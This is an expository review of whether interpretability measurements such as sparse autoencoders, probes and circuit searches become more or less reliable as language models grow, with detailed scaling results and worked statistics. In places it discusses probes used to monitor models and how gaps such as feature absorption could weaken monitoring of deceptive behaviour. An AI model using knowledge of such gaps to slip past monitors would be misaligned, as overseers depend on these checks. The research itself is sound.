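# Whether measurements of model internals become more or less reliable as models scale

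## What is measured inside a model, and what makes a measurement reliable?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text before it. Its developers choose how it trains and can record every number it computes, but neither explains what the network has learned or how it arrives at a particular output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain both by studying the network's internal representations and computations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the field's roots to work in the 1980s on how networks spread a concept over many units at once. By mid-2024, researchers had applied the field's methods to models with billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.

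Much of the field's evidence comes from small models because they take less compute to study, but the models people rely on are large. Developers have also started to use internal measurements. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) describes small classifiers trained on a model's internals as a standard tool for monitoring language models in real time. It therefore matters whether such measurements become noisier or steadier as models grow. The *subject model* is the model whose internals a researcher measures, and *scale* means its number of parameters unless stated otherwise.

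### Activations, neurons and features

Most current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one token to another, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of neurons that works on each token separately. An *activation* is the vector of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token.

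The layers communicate through the *residual stream*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the running sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all layers so far. Each layer takes its input from this sum. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, but far more neurons than that add to it. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have added to the stream outnumber its dimensions 100 to 1.

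A *neuron* is one coordinate of the MLP's hidden layer. Each neuron's value passes through a nonlinear function on its own, so training may align neurons with meaningful properties of the text. The residual stream has no special coordinates, because rotating it, along with every matrix that acts on it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

Many neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that fired on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and usually study directions that span many neurons instead. A *feature*, in this usage, is a property of the input that the model represents as a direction in activation space. An activation is roughly a sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly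 its property is present. In the same model, Bricken and colleagues found a direction for Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the direction was active. No single neuron corresponded to this direction, and the closest match responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

### Superposition

A space of *m* dimensions holds at most *m* mutually perpendicular directions, so a model that kept all its features perpendicular could represent only *m* of them. Representing more features than there are dimensions is called *superposition*. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks do this when features are rare. The researchers trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network represented the two most important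 ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Because the directions overlap, a reading along one also picks up some of the others, which is called interference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case. Two features, each present with probability *p*, share a single dimension, and the network stores the first minus the second. A readout that treats positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second is wrong only when both are present, which happens with probability *p*². For *p* = 0.01, that is one input in 10,000. A purely linear readout, however, can never account for more than half the variance of either feature, no matter how rare the features are. Whether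 a feature can be recovered therefore depends on the readout as well as the model.

The number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with its dimension, so a residual stream with a few thousand dimensions could in principle hold a very large number of features. Researchers disagree about how much trained language models use this capacity. If a layer holds more features than it has dimensions, methods such as principal component analysis return too few directions, because they return at most one per dimension. This possibility led researchers to dictionary learning, which looks for more directions than the activation has dimensions and assumes that only a few of them are in use at any moment.

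### Dictionaries, probes and circuits

The *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is the usual way to learn such a dictionary. It is a second, much simpler network, which researchers train on activations collected from the subject model. Its encoder turns an activation **x** into a long list of coefficients **z**, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_d$$

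ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, the **b** terms are learned offsets, and each column of the decoder matrix $W_d$ is one direction in the dictionary. Training minimises

$$\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{z}\rVert_1$$

where the first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises large or numerous coefficients, and λ sets the balance between the two. Later designs control sparsity differently. TopK, for instance, keeps only the largest few coefficients and sets the rest to zero. Each entry of **z** is a *latent*, and the number of latents is the *dictionary width*. A latent is only a candidate for a feature of the model. Nothing in the loss rewards a match with the directions that the model itself uses, so an SAE can reconstruct activations well and still carve them up in its own way.

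A *probe* tests for a property that the researcher has already named. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes the subject model as mapping an input *x* to an activation $f_l(x)$ at layer *l*, and the probe as a classifier *g* that maps this activation to a label *z*. The linear version, which *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced, takes a weighted sum of the activation's entries and compares it with a threshold. To build a truth probe, researchers run the model on statements already marked true or false, store the activations, and fit the weights that best separate the two groups. A good score on new statements shows that the property can be read from the activations. As Shi and colleagues point out, it does not show that the model uses the property, since even randomly initialised networks make many properties of their input linearly readable.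 Their two-features-in-one-dimension case shows that a linear probe can also score badly on a property that the activations do contain.

A *circuit* describes computation, where dictionaries and probes describe what is stored. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, define it as a sparse subgraph of the model's components and connections that recovers a substantial part of the full model's performance on a task. Nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks, and an edge means that one component takes in what another has written to the residual stream. The standard way to find the important edges is activation patching, which needs three runs of the model. Take subject–verb agreement. The clean run uses a prompt with a plural subject, "The keys", and the corrupted run uses "The key". In the patched run the researcher gives the model the clean prompt again, but replaces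 one component's activation with its value from the corrupted run. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, write the effect of a component *e* as

$$S(e) = Y\big(x, M_e(x_{\mathrm{corr}})\big) - Y\big(x, M_e(x)\big)$$

Here *Y* is a score for the model's output, such as its preference for "are" over "is", and $M_e$ is the component's activation. If the preference is 3.0 in the clean run and 1.0 in the patched run, the effect is −2.0, and the component evidently carries information about grammatical number. The researcher averages these effects over many prompts, keeps the edges with the largest effects, and checks how closely the remaining subgraph alone reproduces the model's behaviour, which is called *faithfulness*. Measuring the effects exactly takes two passes through the model per edge and prompt, so most studies estimate them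 from gradients.

### Reliability and validity

Each of these procedures involves arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that starts an SAE's training, the sample of labelled statements, or the wording of a prompt. A measurement is *reliable* to the extent that its result stays the same when such choices change, and *valid* to the extent that it captures what it is supposed to measure. The distinction comes from psychological testing, where high reliability is necessary but not sufficient for high validity (*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, 2025).

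Random error in a measurement weakens its correlation with everything else. If a measurement has reliability *r*, its correlation with a criterion cannot exceed √*r*, even if the criterion is measured perfectly. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives the example of a personality inventory with a reliability of 0.40, whose correlation with any criterion cannot exceed about 0.63.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran each test in SAEBench, the standard suite for judging sparse autoencoders (SAEs), five times on the same SAE with different seeds. Since the SAE never changed, any spread in the scores was *evaluation noise*, variation that the measuring procedure itself introduces. The standard deviation was about 0.2% of the mean for one family of probing tests, but 23% for targeted probe perturbation when that test removed 50 latents. Targeted probe perturbation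 switches off the latents most tied to one class and checks that a probe for that class gets worse by more than probes for other classes do. Chanin calculates that two single runs must differ by about 3.9 standard deviations for the difference to be trusted at the 95% level. For targeted probe perturbation with 50 latents removed, that is a difference of 0.083, and the average score was 0.094.

Removing 500 latents brought the noise down to 2.8%, but at that setting the score fell as SAEs trained for longer, so an untrained dictionary would have looked better than a trained one. The test was fairly repeatable but measured the wrong thing. Probes can fail in the same way. Shi and colleagues cite a study of a chess-playing transformer in which probes on a randomly initialised network scored 0.89 for castling rights, because castling rights correlate with the move number and the form of the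 transcript.

Some variation between repeats is real, because a component matters more on some prompts than on others. Méloux and colleagues found that patching effects in a small model differed widely between prompts from the same task, even when the effects were computed exactly rather than approximated. They therefore treat a circuit as a statistical estimate. To see how much it depends on the sample, they redraw the dataset 100 times and rerun the whole search each time. They test the effect of method separately, by changing choices such as how they corrupt the prompt or average the effects. One circuit from one dataset is not enough to tell how much the result depends on the sample or the method.

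### Three numbers for agreement and accuracy

The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) expresses reliability as a share of variance. Suppose a researcher scores a set of latents several times, with a different random sample of text each time. Part of the variance in the scores comes from lasting differences between latents, and the rest from the same latent scoring differently on different occasions. Then

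$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

If the variance is 0.04 between latents and 0.01 within them, the ICC is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.01) = 0.8. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) rates an ICC of 0.75 or above as good, 0.50 to 0.75 as moderate and anything lower as poor.

The ICC depends on how much the items vary as well as on the noise, which complicates comparisons between models of different sizes. If a larger model's latents were all about equally easy to score, so that the variance between them fell to 0.01 while the noise stayed at 0.01, the ICC would drop from 0.8 to 0.5 even though the measurement was as precise as before. The interpretation of a low ICC also depends on which choice the researcher varies. Van der Ben and colleagues note that a latent that scores well on web text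 and badly on Wikipedia may be specific to a topic, in which case a low ICC across corpora partly reflects the latent itself rather than only measurement noise.

When the result is a set, such as the edges of a circuit or the ten best latents, the natural comparison is the *Jaccard overlap*, the number of items that two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 edges each with 60 in common have an overlap of 60 / 140, or about 0.43. The overlap expected by chance depends on the size of the pool. Two random picks of ten latents overlap by about 0.02 when drawn from 250 latents and by about 0.002 when drawn from 2,500. Raw overlaps from models with different numbers of components are therefore not directly comparable, and van der Ben and colleagues report theirs as multiples of chance. A low overlap need not mean that either set is wrong. Makou and colleagues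 repeatedly extracted circuits for the same copying task and obtained different edges that carried out the same computation.

The usual score for a probe is the *AUROC*, the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a probe gives three true statements the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two false ones 0.5 and 0.2. It orders five of the six true–false pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gets 1. The same proportional reduction in error raises the AUROC by less as it nears 1, so Wu and Wei use the *probe error*, 1 − AUROC. An AUROC compares the probe with labels, so by itself it gives little evidence about reliability. That evidence would come from how much AUROCs, or individual predictions, vary across probes trained with different seeds or different samples of labels.

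### What grows when something "scales"

Interpretability papers report scaling results for at least four quantities, only one of which is the size of the model being studied. Wu and Wei vary model size, using 20 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

Bricken and colleagues used a single model, a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, and trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on it. Any changes across those dictionaries, including the tendency of one latent to split into several narrower ones, were therefore due to the growth in dictionary size. Dictionary size also doesn't show how many features a model has. Shi and colleagues mention a dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, in which only about 12 million of the 34 million latents ever fired.

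The instrument's training data can grow too. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activations because the latents looked sharper to them with more data, and Wu and Wei trained probes on between 32 and a million labelled examples. Finally, researchers can change the explainer, a separate language model that writes a description of each latent. They score each description by how well it predicts when the latent fires. A newer explainer may raise that score even if the subject model and the dictionary stay the same.

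These quantities are hard to separate because a larger subject model often changes the instrument as well. A linear probe has one weight for each dimension of the activation, so a wider model needs a larger probe. A dictionary whose width is held fixed becomes effectively coarser as the model gets wider. A width of 16,384 latents is 32 times the dimension of a 512-dimensional stream but only 4 times that of a 4,096-dimensional one.

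Even in a clean comparison across subject models, a lower probe error doesn't necessarily mean that the measurement is more reliable. Wu and Wei trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, with a million labels for each model, and the error fell from 0.18 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.056 in the largest. They separate the lowest error that a model of a given size allows from the extra error caused by having too few labels. With a million labels the extra error is small, so most of the improvement comes from the larger models representing truth in a form that a probe can read more easily. This makes the probes more useful, but an equally noisy measurement would also make fewer errors if the things it had to distinguish were further apart. To show that the measurement itself has become more reliable, a study has to repeat it at each model size, with new seeds or samples, and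 compare the spread.

### Why scale could push either way

There are good reasons to expect larger models to be harder to measure. They probably represent more features. Bricken and colleagues chose a one-layer model partly because it was likely to have few enough features for a modest dictionary to cover. Larger models also have more components, and doubling the number of components roughly quadruples the number of possible connections between them. A circuit search then has to choose among many more candidates of similar importance, and small errors in the estimated effects can change which ones it keeps. Exact patching also takes a lot of compute, which pushes researchers towards gradient approximations, and Méloux and colleagues found that these add noise of their own.

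One argument that measurements become more reliable with scale is that larger models have more room for features and represent them more cleanly. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues use a working definition of a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. On that view, polysemantic neurons result from too little space. Even without dedicated neurons, extra dimensions should reduce interference between features. Shi and colleagues review a classical bound which implies that, when features far outnumber the *m* dimensions, the average squared overlap between their directions is at least about 1/*m*. At that minimum, the root-mean-square overlap is 0.044 in 512 dimensions and 0.011 in 8,192.

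A linear reader, though, picks up the combined interference from all the features active at once. If *k* features are active, with unit strength and random sign, and the directions in *m* dimensions are as well spread as the bound permits, the interference has a variance of about *k*/*m*. With 50 active features, that gives a typical error of 0.31 in 512 dimensions and 0.08 in 8,192, against a signal of 1. This improvement depends on *k* staying constant. A larger model may well have more features active at once, and if *k* rises in proportion to the width, a reading in the larger model is as noisy as in the small one.

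## How much of a larger model can a dictionary reconstruct?

A dictionary's latents describe only the part of an activation that the dictionary reconstructs. If it reconstructs a smaller share of a larger model's activations, its latents describe that model less completely, no matter how repeatable they are.

### Measuring what a dictionary misses

The simplest score compares the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ with the activation **x**. Researchers divide the squared error by the error they would make if they always guessed the mean activation $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$:

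$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2}$$

This is the *fraction of variance unexplained* (FVU), also known as normalised mean squared error. *Explained variance* is 1 − FVU. Both scores weight each direction by its variance, regardless of how much the model uses it.

To see how much the missing part matters to the model, researchers put $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ in place of **x** at one layer and let the model carry on from there. The *added loss* is the resulting rise in cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to the correct next token. Many papers turn this into a percentage of *loss recovered*:

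$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss when zeros replace the activation. Zeroing the residual stream ruins the model's predictions, so $L_{\text{zero}}$ is very high and even a poor reconstruction recovers most of the gap.

The same percentage can also mean a bigger drop in capability for a better model. Suppose zeroing adds 5 nats (natural-log units) of loss in both a small model and a large one. A dictionary that recovers 98% of that leaves 0.1 nats of added loss in each. But each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last. If the reducible part of the loss falls as compute to the power −0.05, raising it from 2.0 to 2.1 cancels a 2.7-fold increase in training compute, while raising it from 1.0 to 1.1 cancels a 6.7-fold increase.

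Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, inserted dictionary reconstructions at the middle layer of models from Pythia, an open family trained in several sizes. The loss of Pythia-1.4B rose from 3.19 to 3.30, still far better than the 3.95 of the unmodified Pythia-160M. The loss of Pythia-6.9B rose from 2.97 to 3.20, slightly worse than that of the unmodified Pythia-1.4B, so the larger model lost the whole benefit of having five times as many parameters. These dictionaries were small, only four times as wide as the residual stream, and better ones would raise the loss less.

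### The GPT-4 dictionary

The best-known scaling study, *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), came from OpenAI in 2024. It used the TopK design, which sets the number of active latents, *k*, directly. This removed the need to tune a sparsity penalty, which tends to shrink every coefficient. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents were dead, meaning they never fired. Gao and colleagues initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that trained dead latents on the remaining error. With these changes, only 7% of latents were dead in their largest dictionary.

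For GPT-4, at a layer five-sixths of the way through the model, they fitted this law for the error of a fully trained dictionary with *n* latents:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k\,\ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}$$

Only the first term depends on the dictionary's width. At *k* = 32 it falls as $n^{-0.163}$, so each doubling of the width reduces it by about 11%. The other term is the minimum error at any width, 0.20 at *k* = 32 and 0.16 at *k* = 512. At *k* = 32, the formula gives an error of 0.47 for 32,768 latents and 0.30 for 16 million, if it still holds at that size.

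They fitted a separate law for training compute *C*, measured as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute: $L = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}$. They considered this approach less principled because widening the dictionary loosens the bottleneck, which can make a low error easier to reach.

Gao and colleagues also varied the subject model, using a series that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup. With *k* fixed at 32, larger models needed wider dictionaries to reach the same error, and the error fell more slowly as width increased. This is direct evidence that reconstruction gets harder with scale, though the fixed *k* may account for part of the effect. If a larger model has more features active at once, 32 latents cover a smaller share of them, even if each feature is as easy to find as in a smaller model.

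The largest dictionary in "Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" had 16 million latents and was trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. It recovered 98.2% of the loss, but when its reconstruction replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

Later work on open models has found similar limits. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) fitted a law to 96 dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B, with an average of 32 active latents. The fitted ceiling on explained variance is 0.76, so the floor on unexplained variance is 0.24, close to the 0.20 for GPT-4 at the same sparsity. Their best dictionary reached 0.72 explained variance. They also trained dictionaries with about 32,000 latents on three sizes of Qwen3. Explained variance was highest in the 1.7-billion-parameter model,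 at 0.796, and lowest in the 8-billion one, at 0.743. This agrees with the GPT-4 result, but it is based on single training runs at one dictionary width.

### The error that wider dictionaries leave

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2025) examines what is in the part that the fitted floors imply is permanently missing. It uses Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, and a similar collection for Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active latents, the unexplained fraction followed $0.186 + 2.708\,W^{-0.317}$, where *W* is the dictionary width. By this formula, widening the dictionary from 16,000 latents to a million lowers the unexplained fraction from 0.31 to 0.22.

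They split the error by fitting the matrix *B* that best predicts it from the activation itself:

$$\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}} = B\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{r}$$

The *linear error* is $B\mathbf{x}$, and the *nonlinear error* is the remainder $\mathbf{r}$. If a dictionary has no latent for a feature, that feature's whole contribution becomes part of the error. The contribution lies along a fixed direction, so a linear map can largely recover it from the activation. Linear error can therefore include features that a wider dictionary would learn.

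The measurements fit this account. At layer 20, the nonlinear error stayed at about 12% of the total variance at every width, so extra latents improved reconstruction by reducing the linear error. If both trends continue, an extremely wide dictionary would still miss 18.6% of the variance, of which 12.2 points would be nonlinear and 6.4 linear. The remaining linear error could come from dense structure, which is present on most tokens and which a sparse code represents badly. Engels and colleagues suggest adding a small non-sparse channel to dictionaries to capture it.

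Nonlinear error is a bigger problem for the method, because it probably does not consist of features that simply lack a latent. When Engels and colleagues trained new dictionaries on each kind of error, the one for nonlinear error left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for linear error. The latents for nonlinear error were also about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are modest, but nonlinear error, like linear error, increased the model's loss roughly in proportion to the size of the error.

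Two attempts to reduce the nonlinear error had limited success. A stronger search for coefficients, with the dictionary frozen, cut the total error by 3–5% but barely changed the nonlinear part. Reconstructions of the components that feed into the layer predicted between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error. This error may stay nearly constant only in middle layers, since at other layers it fell somewhat as dictionaries widened. Engels and colleagues varied the dictionary rather than the subject model, so their results don't show whether the nonlinear share grows with model size.

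### Curved features

Some of the missing variance may come from features that span more than one dimension, which researchers call *feature manifolds*. For example, language models represent some cyclic concepts, such as the days of the week, as points around a circle. A dictionary can cover a circle with four latents, one for each of the positive and negative directions along two axes. It can also give each short arc its own latent, and each added latent lowers the training loss a little more.

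Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, asked when these small gains would crowd out rarer features. They treat training as a choice of how many latents $n_i$ to spend on each feature *i*, given *N* latents in total:

$$\text{minimise } \sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

Here $p_i$ is how often feature $i$ occurs and $L_i$ is the loss on it. An ordinary feature needs only one latent, and extra latents don't help. If all features are like this, the best dictionary learns the $N$ most common ones.

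Now suppose that every feature is curved, with a loss that falls as $n^{-\beta}$, and that frequencies fall with rank as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. At the optimum, one more latent must be worth the same on every feature, which gives

$$n_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$$

If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to *N*. If β is smaller, the most common features take up a fixed share of all latents however wide the dictionary gets, and the number of features found grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$, a regime Michaud and colleagues call pathological. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, a dictionary with ten times as many latents finds only five times as many features. Even a single curved feature can cause this. In a simulation where only the most common feature was curved, a dictionary of 100 million latents found 3 million features.

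Whether real dictionaries behave this way depends on the shape of the manifolds. Michaud and colleagues trained dictionaries on artificial manifolds. On hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, the loss kept falling slowly up to at least 10,000 latents, with β around 0.05. When the points also varied in distance from the centre, as they would if a feature varied in strength, the loss levelled off after about two latents per dimension. Michaud and colleagues consider this case more realistic, and it is their strongest argument that manifolds may do little harm in practice.

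Their evidence from real models is inconclusive. In Gemma Scope, the firing rates of latents fell with rank, with slopes between −0.57 and −0.74. They infer an α of about 0.5 to 0.7 from these slopes, but in their own formula the slope equals −(1 + α), which would make α negative. They also looked for large groups of latents pointing in nearly the same direction, which a finely tiled manifold would produce. They found only 10 to 100 such latents in some dictionaries, and in the one dictionary they examined closely, the nearest neighbour of each such latent never fired. They leave open whether real dictionaries are in the pathological regime.

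Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, connected the shape of activations to the scaling laws. They fitted a law at each of the 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 844 Gemma Scope dictionaries. The rate at which error fell with width varied greatly between layers, so a law fitted at one layer is weak evidence about the rest of a model. At the relative depth that Gao and colleagues had used, the exponent was within about 0.03 of the GPT-4 exponent of 0.181. The curvature of the activations alone accounted for 93% of the variation between layers in the 9B model.

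Curvature and the number of local dimensions are correlated in real models, so Zaher and colleagues varied them separately in 150 artificial datasets. The number of dimensions mainly determined how quickly reconstruction improved as dictionaries got wider, and curvature mainly determined how much error remained at the largest width. The dictionaries reconstructed the flat datasets almost perfectly. If larger models' activations were more curved, wide dictionaries would therefore leave more error, but two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

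### Massive activations

A few tokens, often including the first in a text, have enormous values in a handful of coordinates. These *massive activations* draw attention from other tokens, and removing them can badly damage the model. They also greatly increase the variance of activations along one direction, the first principal component (PC1). Delisle and Tan found that PC1 accounted for 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the models they tested.

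This makes explained variance misleading. If PC1 holds a share $w_1$ of the variance and the dictionary reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{outside PC1}} \approx \frac{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}}}{1-w_1}$$

In Qwen-2.5-7B, the first principal component (PC1) accounted for 99.89% of the total variance ($w_1$). Dictionaries explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside PC1. The size of this distortion depends on preprocessing. Gao and colleagues first rescaled every activation to the same length, and for their GPT-2 dictionaries the error on total variance and the error outside PC1 were nearly equal.

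Massive activations also distort what the dictionary learns. One latent pointing along PC1 would be enough to reconstruct the PC1 component. But TopK limits the number of active latents, not the size of their coefficients, so several latents that point partly along PC1 can do just as well if their components in other directions cancel. Different training runs learn different sets of these latents. Removing any one of them disrupts the cancellation and damages the model's predictions, which makes that latent look important. These latents also take up many of the 64 active slots. In Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 active latents were at least slightly aligned with PC1 on tokens with massive activations, compared with 27 on ordinary tokens.

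Delisle and Tan's remedy, the *bypass*, subtracts each activation's PC1 component, trains the dictionary on what is left, and adds the component back before the activation returns to the model. In Qwen-2.5-7B, this reduced the error outside PC1 by 34% and the added loss by 44%. In eight other models, the error fell by only 0.8–4.9%.

The bypass had a mixed effect on interpretability. In eight models, Delisle and Tan scored language-model descriptions of the 100 latents whose removal did the most damage. The AUROC rose from 0.551 to 0.732 on Pythia-1.4B, and also rose on GPT-2, two other Pythia models and Qwen-2.5-7B. It fell from 0.835 to 0.742 on Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.800 to 0.760 on Gemma-2-2B, and hardly changed on Gemma-2-9B. For randomly chosen latents, the bypass changed the score by about 0.03 at most in any model, so it mainly changes which latents rank as important. In Llama, the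 latents that split PC1 between them fire almost only on the token that marks the start of a text. These are easy to describe, which may be why losing them lowered the average score.

The same experiments include a comparison across model sizes. The table gives the results for Pythia, with 64 active latents in each dictionary.

| Model | Total variance explained | Unexplained outside PC1 | Unexplained outside PC1, with bypass |
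|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 98.0% | 11.3% | 11.2% |
| Pythia-160M | 99.0% | 14.9% | 14.7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 99.1% | 22.7% | 22.3% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 98.7% | 28.4% | 27.8% |

As model size increases, the usual score barely changes, but the error outside PC1 grows by a factor of two and a half. The bypass makes little difference to that growth, so massive activations mask the growth but don't cause it. Training noise doesn't explain it either, because repeated trainings on Pythia-1.4B gave errors within a small fraction of a percentage point of each other. In Gemma 2, the error rose much less, from 20.8% in the 2B model to 21.7% in the 9B.

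Much of the growth in error in Pythia probably comes from the fixed budget of 64 active latents, which is one for every 8 dimensions of the residual stream in Pythia-70M but one for every 64 in Pythia-6.9B. Principal component analysis (PCA) with 64 components is limited in the same way, and its error outside PC1 rose from 34% to 74%. The dictionaries' error was about 35% of PCA's in the three smaller models and 38% in the largest, so they did almost as well relative to PCA at every size. The largest dictionary probably also had too little training data. Delisle and Tan trained its 16,384 latents on 5 million distinct activations, whereas Koriagin and colleagues needed at least 8 million to get the best results from a dictionary of about that width on Llama-3.1-8B.

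## Do features split and miss cases more often as dictionaries and models grow?

Researchers usually decide what a latent means by reading text that it fires on. If every example is a word beginning with S, they call it a "starts with S" latent and expect it to fire on other words beginning with S. But it can fail to fire on some of them, even when the dictionary reconstructs the activations well.

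In *feature splitting*, a wider dictionary replaces one latent with several narrower ones. Bricken and colleagues, who first described it, found a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a wider dictionary, separate latents fired on letters in base64, digits in base64 and base64 that encoded ASCII text. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar split in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, where one latent fired on words starting with a lowercase "l" and another on those starting with a capital "L". Splits like this do little harm, because both latents are easy to find and describe.

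In *feature absorption*, a general latent fails to fire on some of its cases because a more specific latent covers them. At layer 3 of the same model, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. F1 combines precision (the share of a classifier's positives that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases it catches). A latent with perfect precision that caught two-thirds of the cases would score 0.8. The "starts with S" latent did not fire on "short", although the model could spell the word and a linear probe correctly identified its first letter. A latent for the word "short" fired instead.

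The "short" latent also carried information about the first letter. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the probe as the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Setting it to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than zeroing any other latent. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from its direction, zeroing it had no significant effect.

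Reading examples where the main latent fires would not reveal this gap. A latent that seemed to track deceptive behaviour could have similar gaps, which would make it a poor basis for monitoring.

### Why a sparsity penalty leads to absorption

Absorption arises when one feature implies another. Suppose "starts with S" has direction **p** and "short" has direction **c**, where **p** and **c** are perpendicular unit vectors. The activation on "short" is then **p** + **c**. A dictionary with one latent for each feature reconstructs this activation using two latents, each with a coefficient of 1, so the sparsity penalty is proportional to 2.

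The dictionary could instead give the "short" latent the combined direction (**p** + **c**)/√2 and turn the "starts with S" latent off for this word. One latent with a coefficient of √2, or about 1.41, gives the same perfect reconstruction at a lower penalty. This works only because "short" never occurs without "starts with S". If the two features were independent, the combined direction would wrongly add **p** whenever **c** appeared alone.

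Chanin and colleagues tested for absorption using four artificial features in 50 dimensions. One was present on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the features were independent, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. When one of the 5% features occurred only alongside the 25% feature, the rarer feature's latent learned the combined direction of both, and the common feature's latent switched off whenever the rarer feature was present. For that pair, this absorption lowers the average number of active latents from 0.30 to 0.25. More training data would not remove the problem, because the dictionary with absorption has the lower loss.

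### Measuring splits and absorption with first letters

The first letter of a word makes a convenient test because the correct answer is known for every word. Chanin and colleagues gave the model a few worked examples followed by a new word, and recorded the activation on that word. They also trained a linear probe for each letter as a reference.

Chanin and colleagues detected splits with *k-sparse probing*, which trains a probe on only *k* latents. They first fit a probe to all the latents with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero, then kept the *k* latents with the largest weights and trained a new probe on those. If a single latent represents the letter, adding another barely improves the probe, so they counted a split whenever one more latent raised F1 by over 0.03. F1 stayed roughly constant for "N" as *k* increased, but for "L" it jumped between *k* = 1 and *k* = 2 because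 the probe needed both the lowercase and the uppercase latent.

Because k-sparse probing uses only how strongly latents fire, it gives no information about their directions. In a later audit, Chanin shuffled the directions of a Gemma Scope dictionary among its latents, and the five-latent probing accuracy hardly moved, from 0.858 to 0.857. A dictionary with random weights and the same number of active latents still scored 0.744. The test for absorption therefore adds an intervention on the model:

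1. Find the words that the reference probe classifies correctly but on which none of the letter's main latents fires.
2. Estimate how much each active latent contributes to the model's preference for the correct letter.
3. Count the word as absorbed if the largest contributor points at least slightly in the probe's direction (a cosine similarity above 0.025) and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.

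$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{absorbed words}}{\text{words the probe classifies correctly}}$$

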